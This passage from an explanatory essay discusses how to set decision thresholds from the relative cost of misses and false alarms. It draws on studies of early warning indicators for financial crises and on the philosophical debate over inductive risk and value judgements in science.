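A limit on each candidate's own chance of being bad does not drift in this way. Jiang and Yang's factory could set a maximum tolerable failure probability of 10% and get the same rule as with ω = 9. Similarly, Kline and colleagues' λ of 0.25 amounts to requiring 80% confidence before ordering a pair. But setting such a limit is equivalent to setting ω, and someone still has to justify the 10% or the 80%.

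### Reporting results over a range

These methods rarely narrow ω to a single number, so the screener should report results over a range, giving the values of ω at which the decision changes and the loss from a wrong choice on either side. Decision curves do this for medical tests. For a list of candidates with equal stakes, the screener can print each candidate's odds of being good so that readers can apply their own cutoff. A candidate with an 80% chance of being good has odds of 4, so it is worth selecting for anyone whose ω is below 4.

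Economists who study early warnings of financial crises often report results this way. Alessi and Detken compared 89 indicators of costly booms in property and share prices across 18 countries. They called a boom costly if economic growth over the next three years fell at least three percentage points short of its potential. An indicator gives a warning when it passes a chosen percentile of its own past values, and the warning is correct if a costly boom begins within six quarters. The loss is

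θ × (share of pre-boom quarters without a warning) + (1 − θ) × (share of other quarters with a false alarm)

where θ is the policymaker's weight on missed booms. A policymaker who ignores the indicators can always limit the loss to θ by never warning, or to 1 − θ by always warning. Alessi and Detken ranked the indicators by how far they reduced the loss below the smaller of these two numbers. The table gives the best indicator for each θ, with the same percentile for every country. The second column converts θ to ω on the assumption that a fifth of all quarters come just before a costly boom.

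| θ | ω | Best indicator (relative to trend) | Pre-boom quarters with a warning | Other quarters with a false alarm | Loss avoided (most possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | Global money supply | 38% | 6% | 0.03 (0.2) |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | Global money supply | 38% | 6% | 0.07 (0.3) |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | Global private credit | 82% | 32% | 0.14 (0.4) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Global private credit | 82% | 32% | 0.25 (0.5) |
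| 0.6 | 0.17 | Global private credit | 88% | 41% | 0.17 (0.4) |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | National GDP | 99% | 63% | 0.07 (0.2) |

Policymakers whose θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can all use global private credit, though they may want different cutoffs. Outside that range the best indicator changes, and none of them helps much. The results are somewhat flattering, because Alessi and Detken chose the percentiles with hindsight. (They called the published version *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (2011).)

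The parameter θ is easy to misread because it weighs error rates instead of individual errors. If a fifth of quarters precede a costly boom, a central banker with a θ of 0.4 treats each missed quarter as about 2.7 times as bad as each false alarm, even though that θ puts more weight on the false alarm rate than on the miss rate.

Peter Sarlin proposed a different loss function in 2013, with a weight of μ on each missed quarter and 1 − μ on each false alarm. In this version ω is (1 − μ)/μ, whatever the base rate. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, show that the two functions lead to the same cutoff if the user recalculates θ whenever the base rate changes. In one of their datasets, the share of quarters that came before a crisis was 22% up to early 2005 and 33% afterwards. With θ fixed at 0.5, a missed quarter would be 3.5 times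 as bad as a false alarm in the first period but twice as bad in the second.

The choice of loss function can determine whether a model looks useful. Suppose five of every 100 quarters precede a crisis, and a model catches 80% of them and gives false alarms in 10% of the rest. In 100 quarters it produces one miss and 9.5 false alarms. If each error adds one unit of loss, the model's loss is 10.5 units, while never warning loses only 5. A θ of 0.5 also appears to weight the errors equally, but under it the same model removes 70% of the loss. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) explains that an imperfect model of a rare event can hardly beat never warning unless the policymaker minds misses much more than false alarms. This model is worth using when ω is between about 1/86 and 0.42.

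Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that Sarlin's approach is too sensitive to small changes in the preference parameter and would be hard for policymakers to use. Part of that sensitivity probably comes from the scale of μ. When crises are rare, most of the relevant values of μ are close to 1, and moving from 0.95 to 0.99 changes ω from 1/19 to 1/99. Stating ω directly avoids this problem. Sarlin's version is otherwise easier to defend, since a missed crisis does not become less harmful when crises become more common.

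Once a policymaker has chosen ω, the break-even rule gives the cutoff, but economists have more often searched past data for the cutoff that would have worked best. Sarlin and von Schweinitz compared the two approaches in simulations with ω set to 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/19. The searched cutoffs varied considerably between simulated datasets, even when ω was fixed. On new data, the break-even cutoff did better on average. It beat the searched cutoff only slightly more than half the time, but its wins tended to be by larger margins than its losses. This result depends on the model's probabilities being roughly calibrated, and searching can still help if the model is overconfident.

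If nobody can state the costs, analysts can look for an indicator that does well on many criteria. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crisis*, took this approach because the costs and benefits of policies to prevent crises are hard to assess. Their criteria included how early and how steadily an indicator signals a crisis. The two indicators that consistently did best were the ratio of credit to GDP, relative to its trend, and the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt.

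### Who should choose

According to GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians minds officials hope*, Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the French central bank, said that political leaders must make "the explicit social choice" about how to balance missed crises against false alarms, and that it is "not a technical choice". This suggests that experts should supply the evidence and politicians should choose ω. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can supply evidence without making such choices themselves. They call the issue inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

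Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that they cannot:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
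5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand far more certainty that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. In terms of the break-even rule, anyone who accepts a hypothesis uses some value of ω, even if they never think about it.

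Other writers had pointed out that values influence which problems scientists study, and that scientists have personal biases. Rudner thought those arguments too weak, because a critic can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that bias is a failure to do it properly. The fourth premise applies even to scientists who do everything right. Rudner concluded that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements instead of making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

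Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this reasoning but rejected the first premise. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor might want to use the batch on children, and a vet on monkeys. Suppose the hypothesis has a 97% chance of being true. The vet, whose ω is 9, needs 90% certainty and should use the vaccine. The doctor, whose ω is 999, needs 99.9% and should not. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis therefore misleads the doctor, and one who rejects it misleads the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user apply their own ω.

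Rudner had already answered this objection in 1953. To report that the probability is 97%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 97%, which requires another judgement about whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. But he counted Rudner's point among several serious difficulties for his own view. The view also needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probabilities of hypotheses, and it doesn't match ordinary scientific practice, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. Jeffrey admitted that these difficulties "may be fatal" to his view, but said that they could not be used to defend the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

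Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her main case was research on whether dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, causes cancer. Pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and toxicologists had to choose a model of what happens at low doses. Suppose 12 of 50 exposed rats have clear tumours and another six have doubtful ones. The tumour rate is 24% or 36% depending on how the pathologist classifies the six, and any probability reported from the study will reflect that choice. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas traces the value-free ideal to philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s, who wanted evidence and reason alone to justify scientific claims.

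A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologist to give each slide a probability and carry the uncertainty through the whole analysis. This would remove some of the hidden judgements, though no study can do it for every choice. It is worth trying because values hidden in the evidence can be counted twice, once in the evidence and again in the decision. Suppose scientists settle doubtful cases on the side of caution, and this triples the odds of harm they report. A regulator who wants to act when the chance of harm is above 10% will then unknowingly act when the true chance is above 3.6%.

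Steele accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's original argument, but in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends its conclusion for scientists who advise on policy. These scientists have to report their beliefs to governments in a required form, which may not fit what they believe. For example, an adviser who thinks the chance of a flood is around 90% may have to call it either "likely" or "very likely". If the government prepares only for "very likely" floods, the adviser's choice of word also determines whether it risks a false alarm or a miss.

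Even if experts could leave ω entirely to others, someone would have to decide whose ω to use. Boone and colleagues raise this question because their patients and professionals disagreed so much. Professionals understand the tests and their consequences better, but patients undergo them and the public pays for them. Suppose an enhanced scan produced 2,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer it found. The median patient would accept it and the median professional would refuse it, so the decision would depend on whom the hospital asked. If it produced only 750, both would accept it, and the hospital could adopt it without deciding whose ω to use.
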